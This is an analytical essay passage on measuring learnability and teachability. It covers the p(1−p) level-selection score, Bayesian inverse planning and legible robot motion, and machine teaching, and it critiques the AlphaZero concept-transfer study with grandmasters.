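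Networks that imitate players of different strengths would also reveal the luck level, because all of them would pass it equally often. In a related analysis, Anghileri's thesis estimates how much strategy each of 20 levels requires by plotting an agent's success rate against how strategically it plays. He used the same random seeds for every agent, so if the seed alone determines whether the bomb appears, strong and weak agents will pass on the same seeds.

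A difference between strong and weak players doesn't show that weak players can learn what strong ones do. Anghileri describes work on Tetris and Puzzle Bobble that distinguished strategy, the ability to choose the best move, from dexterity, the ability to carry it out. A level that requires very fast reactions might separate players clearly, yet twenty attempts might not make anyone much faster.

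Roohi and colleagues' simulated players learn at the same rate on every level. If the luck and skill levels have the same d, the simulation treats them identically. Removing learning from the simulation raised the squared error in pass rates from 0.023 to 0.032, more than removing any other component did. This increase could be due to how the program draws s rather than to real players learning. The program draws s only once per level, so without learning, a simulated player who fails the first attempt can never pass, whereas real players can eventually get lucky. Drawing s again for each attempt, instead of simulating learning, might have reduced the error just as much.

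### The p(1 − p) score

Researchers who train artificial agents face a similar choice of levels. In *unsupervised environment design*, a "teacher" program selects or generates levels for a "student" agent. Following Tzannetos and colleagues, *No Regrets* (2024) defines a level's learnability as

**p(1 − p)**

where p is the student's success rate on that level. The score is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds. It can also be written as ¼ − (p − ½)², so it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a success rate of one half. As *Kinetix* (2024) explains, this steers the teacher away from levels that the student can't solve at all or has already mastered. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the score to choose levels.

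One way to understand the peak is to imagine a student that learns by comparing a successful attempt with a failed one. If it makes two attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance of getting one of each is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 50%, but 18% when p is 10% or 90%.

Another explanation is that p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve for skill and difficulty, which is how fast the success rate p rises with skill. The same gain in skill therefore adds more to a 50% success rate than to a 90% one. For two simple kinds of learner, Tzannetos and colleagues showed that always choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) is the same as choosing the one with the largest expected immediate improvement.

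These explanations assume that success depends on what the student does. Item response models with a discrimination parameter, a, make this assumption explicit:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

The slope is now a × p(1 − p). On the luck level, a is zero, so the success rate is 50% regardless of skill and the slope is zero. Yet the p(1 − p) score is 0.25, the maximum. Comparing its successes and failures would not help a student improve on this level, because nothing it did caused the difference.

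The problem gets worse as training continues. Once the student passes the skill-based level 90% of the time, its score has fallen to 0.09, while the luck-based level still scores 0.25. A teacher that always picks the highest score will keep returning to the luck-based level, much like an observer who keeps watching television noise. This matters less in a maze with a fixed layout, where results vary mainly because the student's choices do. Where chance matters, the teacher could check whether the student's pass rate changes with practice.

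*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that a teacher can also mislead a student about the odds by choosing levels selectively. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in 70% of levels and behind the right door in the rest. A student that always goes left fails on the right-door levels, so a teacher that looks for failures will pick more of them. The student may then learn to go right, which is the wrong choice at the real odds. Sampling levels at the real odds prevents this, but it also stops the teacher from adapting the levels. Jiang and colleagues' method lets the teacher keep adapting them while the student still learns the best behaviour for the real odds.

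### When the learner is a person

Researchers can freeze an agent and have it attempt a level 100 times to measure its pass rate, p. A person may learn from every attempt and is unlikely to make 100 of them, so p usually has to be an average over many people. If half of the players already know the trick and always pass, while the other half never pass, p is 50% and the level gets the ideal score of 0.25. But each player's own p is either 0 or 1, so the level's score for every individual is zero.

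Records of repeated attempts can help tell the two levels apart. On the luck level, players who failed their first attempt would still have a 50% chance of passing on the second. On the skill level, their chance might rise to 55% if one failure had already taught them something. But suppose nobody learns, and half the players always have a 90% chance while the others have a 10% chance. Most of those who fail the first attempt will be weak players, so only 18% of all those who fail will pass the second. In real data, learning could raise the pass rate on the second attempt while the larger share of weak players lowers it, so an unchanged rate wouldn't prove that nobody had learned.

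People can also quit, which limits the value of levels they fail half the time. At a 50% pass rate, one player in eight fails the first three attempts, compared with about one in 300 at 85%, and a player who quits at that point learns nothing from later levels. Roohi and colleagues cite mathematical work that found that systems such as artificial neurons learn best at an 85% success rate. At that rate, p(1 − p) is 0.13, about half its maximum, so even for artificial learners the best success rate seems to depend on the learner.

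Engagement is a separate matter. Roohi and colleagues also cite a study by Lomas and colleagues in which the easiest version of an educational game was the most engaging. In a follow-up, players found moderate difficulty most motivating when they could choose their opponent's skill, but preferred the easiest games when the difficulty was random. Successful puzzle games often make levels gradually harder, then easier again when they introduce something new. A score calculated separately for each level can't represent this effect of order.

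Fatigue can hide learning. A player who has improved enough to pass a level 70% of the time when rested might pass it only 55% of the time at the end of a long session, which would make the level look less useful for learning than it was. Roohi and colleagues' simulation includes boredom but not fatigue.

Players' earlier experience also affects what they learn from a level. Someone who has played other matching games may pass the skill level at once and learn nothing from it, while a beginner may not notice that the candy is special. In the Angry Birds data, people reached each level after playing the earlier ones, but the agents learned every level from scratch. The players could also buy power-ups and extra moves, which the agents couldn't use. A player's success on a later level therefore reflects earlier practice and possibly spending, as well as the level itself.

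Game companies could measure learning more directly. They already test versions of levels on different groups of players, usually to see which version makes fewer people quit. They could randomly assign newcomers to practise on the luck level or the skill level, then give everyone the same new levels that require saving a special candy. If players learned anything useful from the skill level, they should do better than the other group. The company would also have to follow up the players who quit, because otherwise players could appear to have learned from a level when the weakest of them had simply left.

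## How an observer infers a goal from behaviour

When the artifact is a motion or a plan, a computational model can stand in for a spectator who sees part of the behaviour and works out what the agent is trying to do. For example, someone watching a robot's hand move towards two cups can often guess which one it will pick up before it gets there. Researchers have modelled these guesses with Bayes' rule and compared the results with people's judgments.

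### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by running planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out efficient actions. An observer sees the actions and looks for a goal that would make them efficient:

**P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)**

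The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values for all the goals must be rescaled to add up to 1. The last term is how likely each goal seemed before the agent moved. The middle term comes from a model of an agent that usually, but not always, takes the most efficient route. The higher the parameter β, the more reliably the agent takes that route, so a small detour is stronger evidence against a goal and less likely to be noise.

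Suppose an agent walks around a wall and may be heading for door A or door B. If the wall has a gap on the shortest route to B, walking around the wall is evidence against B. If the wall is solid, the same path is not evidence against B, because every route to B goes around the wall.

Baker and colleagues tested this with animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 unfinished paths and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

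The researchers compared three versions of the model with a simple heuristic, which assumes that the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards. The correlations with people's average ratings were:

| Experiment | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Possible stop on the way | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
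| Next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best version of the model fits very well in each experiment, but which version is best differs between experiments, so the results support the general method more than any one account of the goals people consider. The heuristic did nearly as well in the first experiment, because the latest step usually pointed at the most likely goal. It failed when the latest steps were ambiguous but the alien had earlier ignored a gap in the wall. In those cases, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the heuristic predicted about equal ratings.

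The instructions also told participants that the aliens were intelligent and that each was moving towards a goal. This gave participants some of the model's assumptions, so the experiments don't show how often people would make them unprompted.

The aliens were moving dots, whereas the agent in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) has a body. The model also simulates physics, so it can predict, for example, that lifting one block will let the blocks resting on it fall into place. In the model, a plan's probability falls exponentially with the kinetic energy it uses. In three experiments with 60 participants each, the model's inferences correlated at 0.88 with people's judgments about which structure an agent was building or which action it had taken first, and at 0.93 with their judgments about whether it had used one hand or two.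 The model fitted people's judgments better than ChatGPT 5.0 or a version without physics did.

In the third experiment, people rated how difficult it would be for an agent to cross a row of platforms, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the predicted difficulty. The predictions closely match how difficult the crossing looks, but the study didn't measure how often anyone would fall.

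### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists can use the same model to choose movements that make a robot's goal clear. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, from predictable motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between predictable and legible motion to handwriting. People usually write their diaries in their everyday hand, which is predictable, and write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

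The same paper gives a score for each property. If C is the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path, then

**predictability = e^(−C)**

**legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt**

Here G\* is the true goal, and f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. Legibility is therefore a weighted average of the probability the observer assigns to the true goal along the way.

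That probability again comes from Bayes' rule:

**P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−detour)**

The detour is the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching G from the current state, minus the lowest cost of reaching G from the start.

Suppose cups A and B are each 10 units from the robot's hand, the observer considers them equally likely goals, and the cost is path length. After moving 5 units straight towards A, the hand is 5 units from A and 6 from B. The detour is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73.

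If the hand instead exaggerates its path by bending away from B for the first 5 units, it might have 5.2 units left to A and 6.85 to B. The detours are then 0.2 units for A and 1.85 for B, and the probability of A is 0.84. This path makes the goal clearer but is less efficient, since it is 10.2 units long instead of 10, and its predictability score is 18% lower.

If the hand travels in a straight line for the first 5 units and then heads directly for A, the probabilities along each path are:

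| Distance travelled | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Weighting these four moments 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a rough legibility score of 0.61 for the straight path and 0.66 for the exaggerated one. Most of the exaggerated path's advantage comes early, since both paths make the goal obvious by the end.

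Legibility and predictability don't always conflict. If a third cup stood between the other two, the most legible path to it would be the straight one, because bending either way would suggest one of the outer cups. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses these two measures, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies legibility to plans made of separate steps.

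### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two properties conflict in practice. Participants saw videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

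The legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant but small (p = 0.019), and it was weaker for the human character than for the other two. The predictable paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB, whose exaggerated path matched expectations at least as well as its direct one.

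A second study tested how far exaggeration should go. The researchers generated seven paths for the dot by maximizing legibility while limiting the cost to a maximum, also called β but unrelated to Baker and colleagues' β. The seven were the most predictable path and those with limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person saw only one path, and 297 of the 320 recruits gave usable answers. Average scores rose up to a limit of 40 and didn't improve beyond it, but they didn't fall significantly either.

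The score didn't reflect a problem in the middle of the most exaggerated path, because most people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. People were more confident and more accurate with the path limited to 40 than with the predictable path or the path limited to 320. At 320, they were also much more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

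Exaggeration therefore begins to confuse people somewhere between 40 and 320, at least in this scene. The limits are in units of squared speed added up over the path, so they don't translate into a percentage of extra distance that would apply to other robots. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 but calls it significant. This is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies a much smaller value.)

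The observer model can't predict this confusion because it only compares the listed goals with each other. A strange path may be inefficient for both cups, but as long as it is worse for B, the model becomes more confident in A. Adding a third possibility, "something else", fixes this. Suppose the observer gives it a fixed weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a cup that the hand approaches without any detour:

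| First 5 units | Left to A / B | P(A), cups only | P(A), with "something else" | P(something else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 5 / 6 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Exaggerated | 5.2 / 6.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Extremely exaggerated | 7.79 / 10.14 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

With only the two cups, the most extreme path looks clearest. Adding the third possibility makes moderate exaggeration help and extreme exaggeration hurt, as in the human data. Dragan and Srinivasa responded by keeping the cost limit, which they call a "trust region", and they acknowledge that this doesn't correct the model itself.

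Legible motion can also help people working with a robot. In the user study from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control of a robot that was inferring their goal. When its motion was legible, they could see which goal it had inferred and handed over control earlier.

### Different expectations and missing goals

These models assume that observers expect efficient motion. One objection is that people may not expect it, or may have their own ideas about what is efficient, but the assumption has support from psychology. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which infants aged 6 to 12 months expected moving shapes to take efficient routes to their goals. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the assumption as a long-standing principle in theories of how people understand each other, though they consider its origins an open question.

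It is harder to know what people think is efficient for a particular robot. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, another thought it could move only one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. A single cost function can't represent all of these expectations. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning the observer model from data instead of writing it by hand. This could correct a bad guess about people's expectations, but it requires collecting data from people, which a stand-in is supposed to make unnecessary.

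The list of goals can also leave out what the observer wants to know. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide corridor while a robot came the other way. The robot used five control programs, and people rated each for competence and discomfort on nine-point scales:

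| What the robot's motion signals | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of the corridor it is going to | 4.62 | 3.09 |
| Which side it will pass on, chosen in advance | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Which side it will pass on, adapted to the person | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| The passing side that is already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 |

Signalling the destination got the worst average ratings, though not significantly worse than signalling nothing, and led to the most abrupt changes in people's walking. In this corridor, the shortest path was also the most legible, but people needed to know which way to step. The programs made no significant difference to people's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, so smoother walking is not direct evidence of faster inference. The two adaptive programs may also have done better simply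 because they gave people more room.

Goyal and colleagues model an observer's inattention by dividing each cost by a number λ, which is larger for a distracted person. In the two-cup example, doubling λ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.62 on the straight path and from 0.84 to 0.70 on the exaggerated one. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

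*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers short programs instead of choosing from a fixed list of goals. These programs can describe subgoals and the order in which to complete them. This covers many more possible goals, but also makes it easier to infer one the person doesn't have. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer could explain any detour by inventing a stop along the way. Their model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a stop becomes the better explanation only when the detour is large or repeated.

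### Limited foresight and repeated exposure

People also don't plan as far ahead as a good planner would. Suppose a beginner at chess takes a pawn and loses the queen three moves later. An observer who assumes good planning would have to treat this as noise or as evidence that the beginner isn't trying to win. If the observer instead knows that beginners look only one move ahead, they would infer that the beginner wants to win but didn't foresee losing the queen.

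*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) builds this limit on foresight into a model that infers what people want from what they do. The standard model assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. This one combines planners with different planning horizons, in proportions that depend on the situation. It matched participants' behaviour more closely than the standard model on held-out parts of two simulated road tasks. Its estimates of foresight also correlated with separate psychological measures, but on the highway task the estimated change in foresight was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

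Goals and mental limits can be hard to tell apart, because someone who walks past a shortcut may not have noticed it or may have had a reason to avoid it. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) approaches this problem by choosing environments in which people's actions reveal more about how they think. It also cites 2025 work that estimates people's attentional biases from their actions.

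These models account for the limits of the person acting, but a model of a human observer must also account for the observer's own limits. If a chess engine makes a quiet move that wins material ten moves later, an observer model that plans as well as the engine will infer the move's purpose immediately. A club player may not, so the model would overestimate how easily people can understand the move.

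Observers' expectations also change with experience. A robot that always swings wide may look broken the first time and ordinary the tenth. Dragan and Srinivasa's model updates the observer's belief about the current goal but nothing else about the observer, so the cost C stays the same however many paths the observer has seen. They mention preliminary results in which familiarization helped people with motion based on squared speed, but had severe limitations, especially for less natural kinds of motion. Since each person in their study of cost limits saw only one path, the limit of 40 applies to newcomers. Experienced users might tolerate more exaggeration, or need less of it.

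### Recognizing a goal and learning to pursue it

Recognizing an agent's goal is different from learning to pursue it. In the two-cup example, the observer's probability for the right cup rises from 0.5 to 0.84, but only for that reach. If the robot then picks a cup at random for its next reach, the observer starts again at 0.5, so the rise does not show that the observer has become better at unseen cases.

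Baker and colleagues' third experiment is closer to a test of learning because participants had to predict a new path. When an alien repeatedly detoured through the same place, they increasingly expected it to do so from a new starting point too. They learned to predict the alien, but the experiment didn't test whether they got better at finding their own way through a maze.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance when people and a robot worked on a physical task together. This could be because people coordinated better with the robot, so the result doesn't show that they would have done the task better by themselves. Legible motion could also be worse for teaching the task, since anyone who copied the exaggerated reach would learn a longer route.

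Inferring a goal can still teach an observer something useful. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), a simulated observer needs to find out which of several wizards holds an amulet. It compares the expected costs of visiting the wizards itself and of watching another agent do so, then chooses between them. Watching lets it rule out some of the wizards, which shortens its own search. But it learns only about the amulet's location, since it could already plan a route to each wizard.

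## Testing whether a machine's strategy can be taught

Researchers can measure a strategy's teachability directly by having a learner study examples of it and then testing the learner on new cases. When the learner is a program, they can repeat this for many strategies and keep the ones it learns. In the fullest attempt so far, researchers looked for unfamiliar chess ideas inside AlphaZero, used a second network to determine which were teachable, and then tried teaching a few to four grandmasters.

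### Choosing examples for a particular learner

*Machine teaching* is the problem of finding the best lesson for a learner whose way of learning is already known. Let D be a set of examples and A(D) what the learner believes after studying them. The teacher looks for the D that minimizes

**distance from A(D) to the target + cost of D**

where the cost might be the number of examples. The computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu set out the problem in this way in 2015.

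The best lesson depends on the learner. Suppose the target rule is that a number from 0 to 100 is "high" if it is at least 50. Learner A puts the boundary halfway between the largest "low" example and the smallest "high" one. Learner B puts it at the smallest "high" example. Two short lessons would have these results:

| Lesson | Learner A's boundary | Learner B's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 30 is low, 70 is high | 50 | 70 |
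| 49 is low, 51 is high | 50 | 51 |

Learner A learns perfectly from both lessons, so a teacher who used A as a stand-in for people would see no difference between them. But if people learn like B, the first lesson leaves them wrong about every number from 50 to 69.

In *Bayesian teaching*, the learner assigns a probability to each possible rule and updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. The teacher picks the examples that make the correct rule most probable to the learner. Suppose a learner thinks a rule is equally likely to cover the even numbers up to 100 or the multiples of 10 up to 100. The learner also assumes that examples are drawn at random from the numbers the rule covers. If the correct rule is "even numbers", the example 8 raises its probability to 100%, because 8 is not a multiple of 10. The example 60 also fits the rule, but it lowers the rule's probability from 50%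 to 17%, because 60 is five times as likely to be drawn from the 10 multiples of 10 as from the 50 even numbers.

A teacher may also have to work out what the learner already knows. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a task in which a learner moves down a map of numbered circles and collects points, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole map and one route that the learner took, then reveals a single connection. If K is a possible state of the learner's knowledge, and V(K) is the most points the learner can collect with it, the expected benefit of revealing connection x is

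**U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]**

where the sum runs over every possible K. The probability of each K comes from inverse planning, as in Baker and colleagues' model, but the teacher infers missing knowledge instead of a goal.

In one example in the instructions, the learner goes from circle 0 to 1, 5 and 8, and collects 4 points. Going from 5 to 7 would have brought the total to 6, so a learner who plans well can't have known about that connection, and revealing it is worth 2 points. Revealing the connection from 4 to 7 would add a point only if the learner already knows how to get from 1 to 4. If all states of knowledge were equally likely at first, the learner knows this in about a third of the remaining cases, so the expected benefit is about a third of a point.

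Harootonian and colleagues had 12 language models act as the teacher, and this formula described the choices of most of them better than simpler rules such as pointing to the circles with the most points. The task doesn't show whether the same choices would help a person, because the learner was a simulated planner that immediately learns each new connection and then plans perfectly. A person might forget the connection or fail to see its use.

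### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study applies the same idea to a strategy that nobody has described. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported it in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published a revised version in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of weights on the network's internal numbers.

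To find such vectors, they used AlphaZero's search. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations and settles on the line it considers best. The researchers compared that line with inferior lines from the same search. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's internal numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the numbers after t moves of an inferior one. They then looked for a vector v that would

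**minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t**

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every move. Minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The optimization problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

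Suppose the network had just two internal numbers. After one move they are (4, 1) in the chosen line and (4, 0) in the inferior line, and after two moves they are (5, 2) and (6, 1). The vector (0, 1) works because the second number is higher in the chosen line both times. The vector (1, 0) fails because the first number is lower in the chosen line after two moves. (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition as printed, so the real calculation presumably requires some minimum difference.)

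Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several inferior ones that branched off at different points, so that each vector was less likely to mix several ideas. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They took the starting positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept only those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, rated different moves as best.

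The next step is to find *prototypes*, other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. The paper describes the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but notes that this label oversimplifies it.

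### The student network and the two filters

Many of these vectors represent ideas that players already know, or apply to only one position. To remove them, the researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept:

1. They divided the concept's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during its training. They used the latest version whose first choice agreed with the final AlphaZero's in less than 20% of the positions.
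3. They trained the student to match the final AlphaZero's probabilities for every move in the training positions.
4. They measured how often the two agreed on the best move in the test positions.

The training reduces an error called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If AlphaZero gives two moves probabilities of 80% and 20% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83.

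A weak student would probably improve by training on any of AlphaZero's positions, so the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These copies improved much less on the concept's test positions than the student trained on prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, that student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

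However, students that had studied a concept's prototypes also did better on *random* positions than students that had studied random positions. The prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, in which case part of the improvement doesn't come from the concept.

Next came a test of novelty. The researchers fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from one set of patterns or the other:

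**novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games**

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of patterns they tried. A positive score is a reasonable sign that the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games, but grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to use in a game.

For every 1,000 candidates, the two filters have this effect:

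| Filter | Share removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 |
| Teachability | 97.6% | 24 |
| Novelty | 27.1% of those left | about 17 |

Nearly all of the selection therefore happens at the teachability step. The journal version attributes the 97.6% to the rule for choosing a student with less than 20% agreement. This leaves unclear how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn. If most concepts were removed because no early version of AlphaZero had low enough agreement to serve as the student, then the filter mainly selects ideas that the network found difficult before training, and is weaker evidence of how well it learned them.

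### Four grandmasters

In the first phase of the human trial, four current or former world champions solved puzzles made from the prototypes. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and in the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to the preprint, they worked at home, for two hours in the first phase, one hour in the second and two in the third. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong, which makes a lucky guess less likely to score but requires someone to judge the reasoning.

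Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two grandmasters had the same set. The journal version gives the number of puzzles they solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 points |
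| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 points |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 points |

The preprint gave the fourth grandmaster's score after training as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version counts only 15 puzzles in that phase, which raises the score to 47%, but it still gives the gain as 6 points.

The second and third grandmasters' gains could easily be luck, because each set had only 12 puzzles. If a player's real chance of solving a puzzle stayed at one third, the difference between two sets would have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The four results together are more convincing, because the chance of all four players improving without any learning is less than one in 16.

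The results for single concepts are noisier still. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If every puzzle had a 25% chance of success throughout, scores would rise by luck for about four of the 13 and fall for about four. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the table's 11 additional correct answers over 13 concepts. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 whole puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

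The grandmaster who studied one of the concepts solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, he wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn is the only difference, but it weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

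AlphaZero surprised the grandmasters with how it combined familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing material. They called some of its moves "something new" and "not natural", and said that one idea was hard to spot even after they had seen the solution. These comments support the claim that the concepts were unfamiliar, but they don't show that the players had learned them.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training might only have primed the players to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with world champions, who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, they could easily have checked this by also testing each player on a concept that only another player had studied. Priming should have helped with those puzzles too, whereas learning a specific concept should have helped only with puzzles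 from that concept.

### From a network student to a human one

Using the student network to choose what to teach people relies on an argument like this:

1. After studying a concept's prototypes, the network agrees with AlphaZero more often in new positions.
2. It does so because it has learned the concept.
3. People learn from such examples in a similar enough way.
4. People can therefore learn the concept too.

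The results on the test positions support the first claim, since the student hadn't seen those positions. Agreement with AlphaZero is an imperfect measure of how well the student plays, because a different but equally good move gets no credit. But AlphaZero is so strong that copying it should usually improve the student's play. The comparison with random positions gives the second claim some support, but that support is weaker because the same training also helped in random positions.

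The third claim is much less secure. The student is an earlier version of the teacher network, with the same architecture and trained on the same kind of games. It was going to acquire the concept anyway, since the later version did, but a grandmaster might not. The lessons also differed. The network received AlphaZero's probability for every possible move and went through the training positions dozens of times, whereas the grandmasters had an hour with a few lines of play. The preprint itself says that teaching an AI agent "may be inherently different from teaching humans".

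There is some evidence that AlphaZero and people share chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, even though it was never trained on human games. A grandmaster might well be able to learn a new concept built from these. But two learners with the same concepts can still need very different lessons to learn a new one, as learners A and B did with the boundary between low and high numbers. Jiao and colleagues' work on Maia-2 also showed that a network can hold information without using it to choose its moves.

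A less closely related student would make a stronger test, such as a network like Maia, which learned from human games and so starts with human habits. The drawback is that fine-tuning the original Maia to imitate a single player took thousands of games, and a concept comes with far fewer prototypes.

The filter could also reject concepts that people could learn. A person can bring knowledge to a puzzle that a half-trained network lacks, such as familiarity with similar pawn structures from years of practice. The teachability step rejects 976 of 1,000 candidates. If people could learn even a tenth of those, that would be about 98 concepts, several times the 17 or so that survive both filters.

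The human trial could have tested the filter, but it had no control group, and no grandmaster studied a concept that the filter had rejected. The missing results matter because the same gain on accepted concepts is compatible with a good filter and a useless one. With invented figures for the rejected concepts:

| Concepts the grandmasters study | If the filter works | If the filter is useless |
|---|---|---|
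| Accepted | 22 points | 22 points |
| Rejected | 5 points | 22 points |

Schut and colleagues measured only the first row. Their trial is good but preliminary evidence that some of the world's best players can improve at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its analysis for an hour. It provides almost no evidence that the student network selected the right concepts to show them.

They chose this design because world champions have little time, and each puzzle on a rejected concept would have replaced one on a promising concept. They chose top players because they suspected only experts could learn ideas at the edge of human knowledge. This raises the separate question of which people a stand-in should represent.

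### Trials with comparison groups

Studies of simpler strategies have recruited many more people and compared different lessons. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used a game in which players choose a route and can pay to see the rewards along it in advance. An algorithm calculated which rewards were worth paying to see. In one version of the game, early rewards revealed little about later ones, so the best approach was to look at the final destinations first. An automated tutor taught people this strategy by giving them feedback on what they chose to look at.

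Practice with the tutor improved people's decisions more than conventional training did, and the benefit carried over to a harder task and persisted after a delay. This is stronger evidence of learning than the grandmasters' results, because the comparison groups also had training, so practice alone can't explain the difference. But the tutor's strategy can be stated in a sentence, while AlphaZero's concepts were hard to describe, so teaching the strategy successfully is little evidence about whether those concepts can be taught.

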